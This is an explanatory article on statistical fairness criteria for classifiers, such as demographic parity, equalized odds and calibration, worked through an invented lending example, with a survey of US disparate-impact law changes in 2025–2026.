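# Statistical fairness criteria for one-shot classifiers and the methods used to meet them

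## How a classifier that decides once can treat two groups differently

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers to decide whom to interview, and welfare offices to decide whom to investigate. Software usually learns the rule from records of past cases. A one-shot classifier makes a single decision about each person, and no later decision depends on it. A statistical fairness criterion requires some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal across groups such as races or sexes.

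Researchers in educational testing worked out similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning. Interest revived in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in the same records from Broward County, Florida.

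### The parts of a decision

A classifier starts from a person's features X, such as income or past missed payments. The protected attribute A is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups, and X may or may not include it. The outcome Y is 1 if the person has the outcome sought, such as repaying a loan, and 0 if not. Y is unknown at the time of the decision, so most classifiers compute a score R, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the chance that Y = 1, and select everyone whose score is above a threshold. The decision Ŷ is 1 for people selected and 0 for everyone else.

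This set-up assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. A forecast that a student will drop out breaks this assumption if the school responds with extra help. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives college admission as another example, because admission affects whether an applicant ever earns a degree. It contrasts this with diabetes screening, where the clinic's decision does not affect whether the patient has the disease. Lending is a less clear case because Y has to mean "would repay if given this loan", which a lender never observes for the people it turns away.

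### Four results and the rates built from them

Two possible decisions and two possible outcomes make four cells, which together form the confusion matrix. In lending, a true positive (TP) is a loan that the borrower repays and a false positive (FP) is a loan that ends in default. A false negative (FN) is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and a true negative (TN) is a refusal to someone who would have defaulted. Four rates follow from the counts:

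- selection rate = (TP + FP) / all applicants
- true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

TPR and PPV have the same numerator, but an applicant who would repay a loan cares about the TPR, the chance of getting one, while the lender cares about the PPV, the share of its borrowers who will repay. The meaning of "positive" also varies by field. In criminal justice it usually marks the bad outcome, reoffending, so a false positive harms the person judged, whereas in lending it marks repayment, so a false positive is a loan to somebody who fails to repay it.

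Lowering the threshold selects more people who have the outcome and more who lack it, so TPR and FPR rise together. The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random person who has the outcome scores higher than a random person who lacks it. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

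A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who have score s, a share s have the outcome. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s for every score s and group a. The Bayes-optimal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who have the outcome. No other score computed from X has a smaller average squared error. If each kind of error has a fixed loss, the decision rule that minimizes the expected loss is a threshold on r(x). If X includes the protected attribute, r(x) is calibrated within groups.

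The Bayes-optimal score is an ideal, since real data rarely include enough people with each combination of features to estimate it. Ordinary training can still produce scores that are close to calibrated. *Classification* describes a standard model trained to predict income on census data from California, Texas and Florida, without any fairness measures. Its scores were calibrated, with small errors, for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

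### A lender with one threshold

The following invented population has two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The score takes only three values and is calibrated in both groups.

| Score | Group 1: applicants | would repay | would default | Group 2: applicants | would repay | would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
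| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 590 | 410 | 1,000 | 410 | 590 |

The base rate, the share of people who would repay, is 59% in group 1 and 41% in group 2. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1.5 on a default. A loan to a person with score s therefore earns s − 1.5(1 − s) = 2.5s − 1.5 on average, which is positive only when s is above 0.6. The lender expects to lose 1 on each loan at score 0.2, to lose 0.25 at 0.5, and to gain 0.5 at 0.8.

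Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive the general rule for the threshold in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an earlier version of the 2023 paper. The threshold is the sum of the benefit of a true negative and the cost of a false positive, divided by the sum of the benefits of both correct decisions and the costs of both errors. Here the threshold is 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.6, because refusals neither earn nor cost the lender anything.

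Applying the threshold of 0.6 to everybody gives these results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives | 190 | 250 |
| True negatives | 310 | 550 |
| Selection rate | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| TPR | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| FPR | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| PPV | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Lender's profit | 250 | 100 |

Among people who would repay a loan, about two in three in group 1 get one, compared with about two in five in group 2. This happens even though the lender applies the same standard to everyone and its loans are repaid equally often in both groups.

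The PPVs are equal in this example partly because only one score value lies above the threshold. Chouldechova points out that applying a threshold to a calibrated score can produce unequal predictive values. With a threshold of 0.4, for instance, the PPV would be 68.8% in group 1 and 62.0% in group 2.

The score ranks applicants equally well in both groups. As the threshold moves, group 1's ROC curve passes through (24.4%, 67.8%) and (61.0%, 93.2%), and group 2's passes through (6.8%, 39.0%) and (32.2%, 75.6%). The curves differ, but the area under each is 0.754 if ties count as half. Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the Broward County records. Their own estimates of the risk of violent reoffending had an area under the curve of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but at a single threshold the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants.

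The two groups differ in how their members are distributed across the scores. Of the 410 people in group 2 who would repay, 250 have scores of 0.2 or 0.5, as do many people who would default, and the lender cannot tell them apart. In group 1, only 190 of the 590 who would repay are in that position. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The threshold determines how the lender treats an applicant at the margin, while TPR and FPR average over everyone on either side of it. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore argue that unequal error rates reveal more about how risk is distributed within each group than about the quality of the decisions. *Classification* gives the opposing argument, that error rates show whom the classifier's mistakes harm. Both describe the table correctly, but they have different implications for what the lender should do.

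Calibration offers less protection than the example may suggest. Suppose the lender ignored individual records in group 2 and gave all 1,000 applicants in that group a score of 0.41. The scores would still be calibrated, but nobody in group 2 would get a loan, including the 200 people who had scored 0.8. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare deliberately coarse scoring like this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing credit by neighbourhood. If the races default at similar rates within each postcode, a bank that judges applicants by postcode alone can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people who live in postcodes with high default rates.

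### Why deleting the protected attribute does not close the gap

Withholding A from the classifier, a remedy that researchers call fairness through unawareness, achieves nothing in the lending example. The lender's rule doesn't use the group, and because the score is calibrated in both groups, an applicant's group gives no information about repayment beyond what the score gives. If the lender had computed the same scores from income and repayment history alone, the table would be the same.

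Real credit scores show a similar pattern. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for loans at the best rates. At that score, 82% of people overall had no serious default on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. With that cutoff for every race, among people who did not default, black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

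If a model would use A, deleting the column may not stop it, because other features carry the same information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who call these "redundant encodings". *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending by an employee of the lender Upstart, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples.

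Many features can together encode A even if each is only weakly related to it. Visiting a particular website may be only slightly more common among women, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such clues. Suppose we have many independent, normally distributed features, and the average of each differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. One feature identifies a person's group 54% of the time. A hundred together identify it 84% of the time, and four hundred about 98%. A model trained on such data can reconstruct A without anyone intending it, because doing so improves its predictions.

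Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the strength of this encoding by training a second classifier to predict A from the other features and taking the area under its ROC curve. To test when the encoding does harm, they relabelled the disadvantaged group's good outcomes as bad in seven datasets, varied the strength of the proxies, and checked the resulting models against data with the original labels. Proxies combined with false labels could do far more harm than having few members of the group in the training data. This makes sense, since a model can learn the bias in its labels only if it can tell the groups apart.

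One could also delete the proxies, but it is hard to say where to stop. Sharma proposes a test that flags a feature if people with some range of its values belong to a group unusually often. The threshold for "unusually often" has to depend on the group's size. Under a flat rule that 95% of those people must be members, the values would have to be 19 times as likely among members as among non-members for a group that makes up half the population, and about 614 times as likely for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma instead fixes this ratio. At a ratio of 19, a feature would count as a proxy for the smaller group once 37% of the people with some range of its values were members. However, the test examines one feature at a time, so it would not flag any item in the browsing history. Deletion also discards useful information, because many proxies have legitimate uses. Length of credit history,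 for example, reveals age but also helps to predict repayment.

When the other features do not fully encode A and A matters for the outcome, deleting A changes the scores and can make them wrong. COMPAS scores ignore sex, but women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, fewer than half of the women who scored seven out of ten reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who treated equal scores as equal risk would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for men and women.

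### Where one can intervene

Closing a gap like the lender's therefore takes a deliberate change, which can be made at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some past cases more weight. Users of the data can then train any model on it. In-processing changes the training itself, so that the model is optimized for both accuracy and a fairness criterion. *Classification* rates this approach as able to preserve the most accuracy, but it requires access to the raw data and the training software, and a given method often works only with certain kinds of model.

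Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and alters how the lender uses its scores, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. It works even if the lender bought the scores from another company and can't see how they are computed. But it requires the lender to consider an applicant's group when making the decision, which many critics think a fair lender should never do.

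## Equal selection rates

Demographic parity requires a classifier to select the same share of every group. For two groups, this means P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2). The definition does not include the outcome Y, so a lender can check the criterion as soon as it makes its decisions, without waiting to see who repays or knowing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Selection rates are rarely exactly equal, so people measure the gap, either by subtracting one rate from the other or by dividing the lower by the higher. The lender with a threshold of 0.6 selects 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a difference of 30 percentage points and a ratio of 0.4. The two measures can rank gaps differently. Rates of 90% and 80% differ by ten points, as do rates of 12% and 2%, but the ratios are 0.89 and 0.17. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a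 lender approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, but it refuses the second group five times as often.

Conditional demographic parity requires selection rates to be equal across groups among people who share chosen features L, such as the job applied for. That is, for each value l, P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = a) must be the same in every group a. Suppose an employer accepts 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, treating men and women alike in both. If 80% of the men apply for the first job and 80% of the women for the second, the employer selects 52% of the men and 28% of the women, which violates demographic parity even though conditional demographic parity holds. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, found much the same pattern at the University of California, Berkeley, where women applied more often to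 departments that rejected most applicants.

Whether a rule satisfies the criterion depends heavily on the choice of L. If L is the score, the lender's single threshold satisfies it, because everyone with the same score gets the same decision. More generally, a rule that ignores group membership satisfies the criterion if L contains everything the rule uses. Someone who thinks past discrimination has lowered one group's scores will not want to include the score in L.

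### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators use the ratio of selection rates as a rule of thumb. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, they divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8, or four-fifths, it suggests "adverse impact". Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Guidelines in 1978, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

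Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the rule two conditions. The impact ratio must be below 0.8, and the gap must also be statistically significant. Write s for a selection rate and n for a number of applicants, with g for the group in question and h for the most selected group. Then:

- impact ratio = s_g / s_h
- pooled rate p̂ = (s_g n_g + s_h n_h) / (n_g + n_h)
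- z = (s_g − s_h) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_g + 1/n_h) ]

The gap is significant if the absolute value of z is at least 1.96, which would happen only about one time in twenty if both groups had the same underlying probability of selection. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce in that case.

For the lender, the pooled rate is 0.35, the denominator is 0.0213 and z is −14.1. The impact ratio is 0.4, so the lender's rule meets both conditions for adverse impact. With the same selection rates but only ten applicants in each group, z would be −1.4, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Rates of 50% and 45% with 1,000 applicants in each group give a significant z of −2.2, but the ratio is 0.9. The Guidelines are more flexible than these two conditions, and regulators can act on a smaller gap that is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or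 discount a larger one that is based on small numbers.

The rule applies to each job separately, which makes it a form of conditional parity. In Bommasani and colleagues' data from the hiring-software firm pymetrics, the ratios for the main racial groups were all above 0.8 when all applications were pooled, but many individual jobs showed adverse impact.

Computer scientists have borrowed the ratio as a criterion for classifiers. Hardt and colleagues note that one version, by Feldman and colleagues, limits how far a disadvantaged group's selection rate may fall below the other group's, but not how far it may rise above it.

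### Equalising the lender's rates

The lender could achieve demographic parity by refusing everyone. To find the most profitable shared selection rate, suppose it starts with the best applicants in each group and raises both rates together. Up to 20%, every loan goes to somebody with a score of 0.8 and earns 0.5 on average. Between 20% and 50%, group 1 still has applicants at 0.8, but group 2 has run out of them. Each extra pair of loans, one in each group, then earns 0.5 in group 1 and loses 0.25 in group 2 on average, for a net gain of 0.25. Past 50%, further loans lose money in both groups, so the most profitable rate is 50%.

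The lender therefore stops at 50%. Nothing changes for group 1, and all 300 group 2 applicants with a score of 0.5 now get a loan.

| | Group 1 | Group 2, one threshold | Group 2, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 310 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 | 190 |
| False negatives | 190 | 250 | 100 |
| True negatives | 310 | 550 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 50.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
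| TPR | 67.8% | 39.0% | 75.6% |
| FPR | 24.4% | 6.8% | 32.2% |
| PPV | 80.0% | 80.0% | 62.0% |

Of the 300 additional borrowers, 150 repay and 150 default. The gap in true positive rates has reversed, so a person who would repay now has a better chance of a loan in group 2 than in group 1. The PPVs, which were equal, are now 18 points apart. The lender still refuses the 300 group 1 applicants with a score of 0.5, although they are as likely to repay as the 300 it accepts in group 2. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8 instead of full equality, the lender would need to accept only 200 of the 300 in group 2.

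This solution requires the lender to know each applicant's group. Suppose instead that the lender ignores group and accepts a fixed share of the applicants at each score. Compared with group 2, group 1 has 30 percentage points more of its members at 0.8 and 30 points fewer at 0.2. The gap in selection rates is therefore 0.3 times the difference between the shares accepted at 0.8 and at 0.2, and it disappears only if those shares are equal. Since a loan at 0.2 loses more than a loan at 0.8 earns, the most profitable rule that ignores group and equalizes selection rates is to lend to nobody.

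### Two objections

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) argues that a classifier can select groups at equal rates and still treat one of them badly. The criterion restricts how many members of a group are selected, but not which ones. For example, a firm could invite unqualified members of a group to interview, then cite their poor results as a reason not to hire from that group.

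Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without bad intent, when the training data contain few members of one group. Suppose the lender knows so little about group 2 that it picks 500 of that group's applicants at random. The selection rates are equal, but on average 295 of the 500 default, compared with 190 when the lender can use the scores. A lender has a financial reason to choose well, because it bears part of the cost of each default, whereas an employer that interviews people it never intends to hire loses only some time.

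This objection shows that demographic parity is not enough to make a classifier fair, but it doesn't settle whether a fair classifier should satisfy demographic parity along with something else. The other objection, which Hardt and colleagues also credit to Dwork and colleagues, is that a fair classifier should not satisfy demographic parity.

A classifier that predicts every outcome correctly has Ŷ = Y, so each group's selection rate equals its base rate. When base rates differ, it therefore violates demographic parity. In the lending example, its selection rates would be 59% and 41%, and their ratio of 0.69 would fail even the four-fifths rule. A lender that could foresee every repayment would have to make at least 180 deliberate mistakes to equalise the rates, for instance by refusing 180 people in group 1 who it knew would repay. More data or a better model would not remove this conflict,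 because it comes from the base rates. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches what happens.

### When the record is itself a product of discrimination

That argument assumes that the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict, but the recorded outcome is often somebody's judgement. An employer that wants to select good workers may train its classifier on managers' ratings, and a police force that wants to predict crime has only arrest records.

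In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities on which a decision ought to depend, such as ability, from the features and outcomes that people record. One assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the records reflect those qualities accurately. Differences between the groups in the data are then real, and a classifier should be free to act on them. The opposite assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the relevant qualities, so any difference in the data comes from how society produced it. A fair process would then select equal shares of each group. The data cannot show which assumption is true, because nobody observes the qualities directly.

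Suppose that half the workers in each of two groups are good at a job, but managers rate 40% of the good workers in group 2 as poor. The ratings then show base rates of 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, and a classifier that matched the ratings perfectly would select workers at those same rates. It would appear flawless in any test that used the ratings as the truth, including a test of its true and false positive rates.

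Demographic parity can undo this damage exactly only if two conditions hold. First, the managers' errors must fall at random among the good workers in group 2, so that every score in that group is 0.6 times what it should be and the ranking within the group stays correct. Second, the true chances of being a good worker must be distributed the same way in both groups. Taking the same top share of each group then selects the people whom accurate ratings would have selected. If managers are harsher on some members of group 2 than on others, demographic parity still selects the right number of people, but some of them are the wrong ones. If the true chances differ between the groups, it overcorrects.

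Lending fits this argument less well than hiring does. A missed payment is harder to misrecord than a worker's ability, so discrimination is more likely to have acted earlier, for example by keeping one group's wages and savings low. Members of that group then do default more often. Friedler and colleagues allow for such cases with another reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the causes lie outside the individual's control.

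This is a moral argument about who should bear the burden of past injustice, and the additional loans are just as risky if it is right. Under equal rates, 190 people in group 2 default instead of 40, and a default harms the borrower as well as the lender. The case for demographic parity seems strongest where the recorded outcome is a human judgement and being selected carries little risk, as with a job interview, but interviews are also where an employer can most easily meet the criterion in bad faith.

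### Disparate impact law in late 2026

American law has never required demographic parity as such. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face can be illegal if it harms one group more than another and the employer or lender cannot justify it. The Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to include this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress added it to the statute in 1991.

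The Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps in such a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. An impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence at this step.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

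The second step answers much of the objection about perfect predictors. A test that identified good workers without error might have a large disparate impact, but the employer could easily defend it. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, stresses in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law forbids only unjustified impact and so gives employers a reason to check that AI hiring tools measure what a job requires.

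The Trump administration takes the opposite view. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 23 April 2025), argues that disparate impact liability all but forces businesses to engage in "racial balancing". The order makes it federal policy to eliminate the doctrine as far as possible, and tells agencies to give enforcement a low priority and review their pending cases. It also asks the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose the same liability.

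According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, the EEOC had already stopped bringing disparate impact cases when the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026. The opinion calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. It also interprets all three steps of a disparate impact case in employers' favour. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests and background checks do. A worker would need strong evidence that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. On this reading, an impact ratio below 0.8 would seldom lead to liability.

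In July 2026 the federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. That month the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforces. The EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines themselves as well, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, National Law Review reported. By 20 October the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

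None of this changes Title VII. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law. The opinion does not bind the courts, which will decide those claims.

The legal basis for disparate impact claims is weaker in credit, because the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had included the doctrine since 1977 (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). It called the doctrine the "effects test" and inferred it from the Act's legislative history. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule removing the test, effective 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The new text states that the Act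 does not provide for an effects test (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026).

By then the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

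Opponents are challenging the credit rule in court. Advocacy groups and companies had sued by early June. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed another suit in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, jointly published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact liability remains in force under federal and state law, and that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute. They list hiring and lending among the decisions these laws cover. An employer or lender in one of those states would therefore be taking a legal risk if it stopped checking its selection rates because federal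 agencies had lost interest.

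## Equal true positive rates and equal error rates

Demographic parity takes no account of who would repay. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do. Equal opportunity requires people who would repay to get loans equally often in every group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. For two groups:

- equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)
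- equalized odds: the equation above, and also P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2)

Under equalized odds, Ŷ is independent of A given Y. Once we know whether someone would repay, learning their group gives no further information about whether the lender accepted them.

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier rejects, or 1 − TPR, so equal opportunity means equal false negative rates. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Much of the debate is about equal false positive rates in criminal justice, where a false positive harms the person judged. There, they protect defendants who would not reoffend, just as equal opportunity protects loan applicants who would repay.

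A score R satisfies equalized odds if R is independent of A given Y, meaning that P(R > t | Y = y, A = a) is the same in every group for each threshold t and each outcome y. Any single threshold on such a score gives equal true and false positive rates across groups. The lender's score does not satisfy equalized odds, because among people who would repay, 68% of group 1 score 0.8, compared with 39% of group 2.

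With a single threshold of 0.6, those shares are also the true positive rates, so the lender violates equal opportunity. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but here they are 24.4% and 6.8%. It is less obvious who suffers from this second gap, since a loan that ends in default may leave the borrower worse off.

### The case for the criteria

A classifier that predicts every outcome correctly has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group, so it satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates. This classifier would violate demographic parity in the lending example. Hardt and colleagues add that the criteria become easier to meet as predictions improve, so developers who work on accuracy also work towards fairness.

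The name "equal opportunity" comes from the applicants' perspective. People who would repay a loan have, in a sense, earned one, and the criterion gives them the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. It does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default, so it leaves the lender more freedom than equalized odds does.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that the criteria shift the burden of poor prediction from the group to the decision maker. A lender that cannot tell good borrowers in group 2 from bad ones normally refuses them all, and the good borrowers bear much of the burden. Under equalized odds, the lender can do no better in any group than it does in the group it predicts worst, so it has a reason to collect better data on that group.

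The lending example shows the size of this incentive. Suppose new data would split the 300 group 2 applicants who score 0.5 into 150 who score 0.8 and 150 who score 0.2. With one threshold for everyone, the data would be worth 75 to the lender, because it could make 150 more loans that earn 0.5 each. Under equal opportunity, the data would be worth about 133, because the lender would also lose less money by complying. Without the data, the lender's cheapest way to comply is to lend to 236 of the 300 applicants at 0.5, at a loss of 59. With the data, a threshold of 0.6 gives group 2 a TPR of 68.3%, and closing the remaining gap costs about 1.

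### When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

Both criteria depend on Y, so they are only as reliable as the recorded values of Y. In the earlier example, half the workers in each group are good at a job, but managers rate 40% of the good workers in group 2 as poor. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers, the managers mark down people with career breaks, and career breaks are among the classifier's inputs. The classifier learns from the ratings to reject most of those people too.

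| Workers selected | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with good ratings | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Good, with poor ratings | none exist | 20 of 200 |
| Poor, with poor ratings | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| TPR according to the ratings | 80% | 80% |
| FPR according to the ratings | 10% | 10% |
| True TPR | 80% | 52% |

A good worker has an 80% chance of selection in group 1 and a 52% chance in group 2, but an auditor who trusted the ratings would find that the classifier satisfied equalized odds exactly.

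Bad records can also make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose instead that the managers' errors fall at random, and a classifier selects 80% of good workers and 10% of poor workers in both groups. The TPR calculated from the ratings is still right for group 2, since the classifier selects 240 of the 300 workers with good ratings. But the 700 workers with poor ratings now include 200 good ones, and the classifier selects 160 of these along with 50 of the 500 poor workers. The FPR for group 2 therefore appears to be 30%, compared with 10% for group 1. An employer who lowered group 2's apparent FPR to match group 1's would select fewer good workers from the group that the managers had already underrated.

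Corbett-Davies and Goel call such errors label bias. Their example is that American police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that black defendants will reoffend. They see no easy solution. Developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less distorted.

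Sometimes there is no record of the outcome at all. A lender observes repayment only for the people it lends to, and a court never finds out whether a defendant it detained would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the lending example, 400 borrowers in group 1 and 160 in group 2 repay. The lender's records of repayment cover only applicants it accepted, so they contain no false negatives, and the TPR calculated from them is 100% in both groups. The true rates are 67.8% and 39.0%.

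The lender could use its scores to estimate how many of the people it refused would have repaid. For group 2 the estimate is 250, which gives the correct TPR of 39.0%. But this method relies on the scores being calibrated below the threshold, where the lender has no loans to check them against. If 70% of the group 2 applicants with a score of 0.5 would repay, the true TPR is 34.0%.

A lender can find out whether the people it would normally refuse would repay by lending to a random sample of them, though it expects to lose money on each of these loans. It can also use people's records with other lenders, as Hardt and colleagues did in their study of credit scores, but those records cover only people who got credit somewhere.

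### The same statistics from different causes

Even with perfect records, the statistics may not show whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two scenarios that produce identical data. They code A and Y as 1 or −1. In both scenarios the groups are the same size, and 88% of the A = 1 group would repay, compared with 12% of the A = −1 group.

In the profiling scenario, the lender has two features. X₁ equals A and could be, for example, the language an applicant speaks at home. X₂ measures financial activity and equals Y plus standard normal noise. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, so the lender adds a point for everyone in one group and deducts one for everyone in the other. This looks like discrimination. Using X₂ alone seems fairer and satisfies equalized odds.

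In the wealth scenario, the lender has one feature, X₃, which measures wealth. The chance of repayment is 1 / (1 + exp(−2X₃)) in both groups, but one group is richer. Wealth itself is the most accurate score and does not seem discriminatory, but it fails equalized odds. The best score that passes is X₃ − A, which deducts one point from everyone in the richer group and adds one point for everyone in the poorer group.

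Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the data from the two scenarios match. In the profiling scenario, the log-odds of repayment are 2A from the group plus 2X₂ from the finances, or 2(X₁ + X₂). In the wealth scenario, they are 2X₃, where X₃ is wealth. Within each group, wealth has the same distribution that X₁ + X₂ has in the profiling scenario. As a result, the outcome, the group, the most accurate score and the best score under equalized odds have the same joint distribution in both scenarios.

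If the lender accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, the true positive rates are 98% and 50% in both scenarios, and the false positive rates are 50% and 2%. Any test that uses only Y, A and the score must therefore give the same result in both. The most accurate score fails equalized odds but passes a test of whether people with equal scores repay equally often.

Seeing the features would not help an auditor who did not know what they meant. X₃ has the same distribution as X₁ + X₂, so the auditor could not tell from the numbers alone whether X₃ is a real quantity such as wealth or just a financial record with a bonus for one group. Someone has to find out what each feature measures and why it differs between the groups. The same limit applies to demographic parity and every other criterion that uses only outcomes, groups and decisions.

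### One standard, different error rates

The lender's gap arose even though the lender applied the same threshold to everyone. This is the problem of infra-marginality again. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect it almost everywhere, because any two groups are likely to differ in how risk is distributed among their members.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a medical example in their 2023 paper, using a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). If doctors screened everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5%, they would test 79% of the Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who do not. To equalize these false positive rates, doctors would have to leave some people at relatively high risk untested or test some at relatively low risk. Because patients bear the inconvenience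 of the test and get the benefit of treatment themselves, this would make some of them worse off without helping anyone else.

In lending, by contrast, the threshold of 0.6 maximizes the lender's profit, but an applicant who scores 0.5 might gain from a loan even though the lender expects to lose money on it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a bank's best threshold may not be society's best. They propose choosing a better threshold and still applying it to everyone. At 0.4, for instance, the true positive rates would be 93.2% and 75.6%, which is higher for both groups and closer together, but still unequal.

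They also prove that, for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, no policy that maximizes utility has equal false positive rates. "Almost every" means that a set picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem does not apply to perfect prediction, because everyone's risk is then exactly 0 or 1 and so is not continuously distributed. The theorem also concerns exact equality, which is a strict standard for any two measured quantities, so it does not show that the gaps will be large.

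Perhaps a more damaging problem is that an error rate can improve without anyone being treated better. Suppose police begin arresting many black people for minor drug offences, and judges release them because they pose little risk of violence. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because there are more defendants who would not reoffend, while the number of them detained stays the same. Similarly, in lending, if 400 more people from group 2 applied with scores of 0.8, that group's TPR would rise from 39.0% to 65.8%, but the decision on every existing applicant would stay the same.

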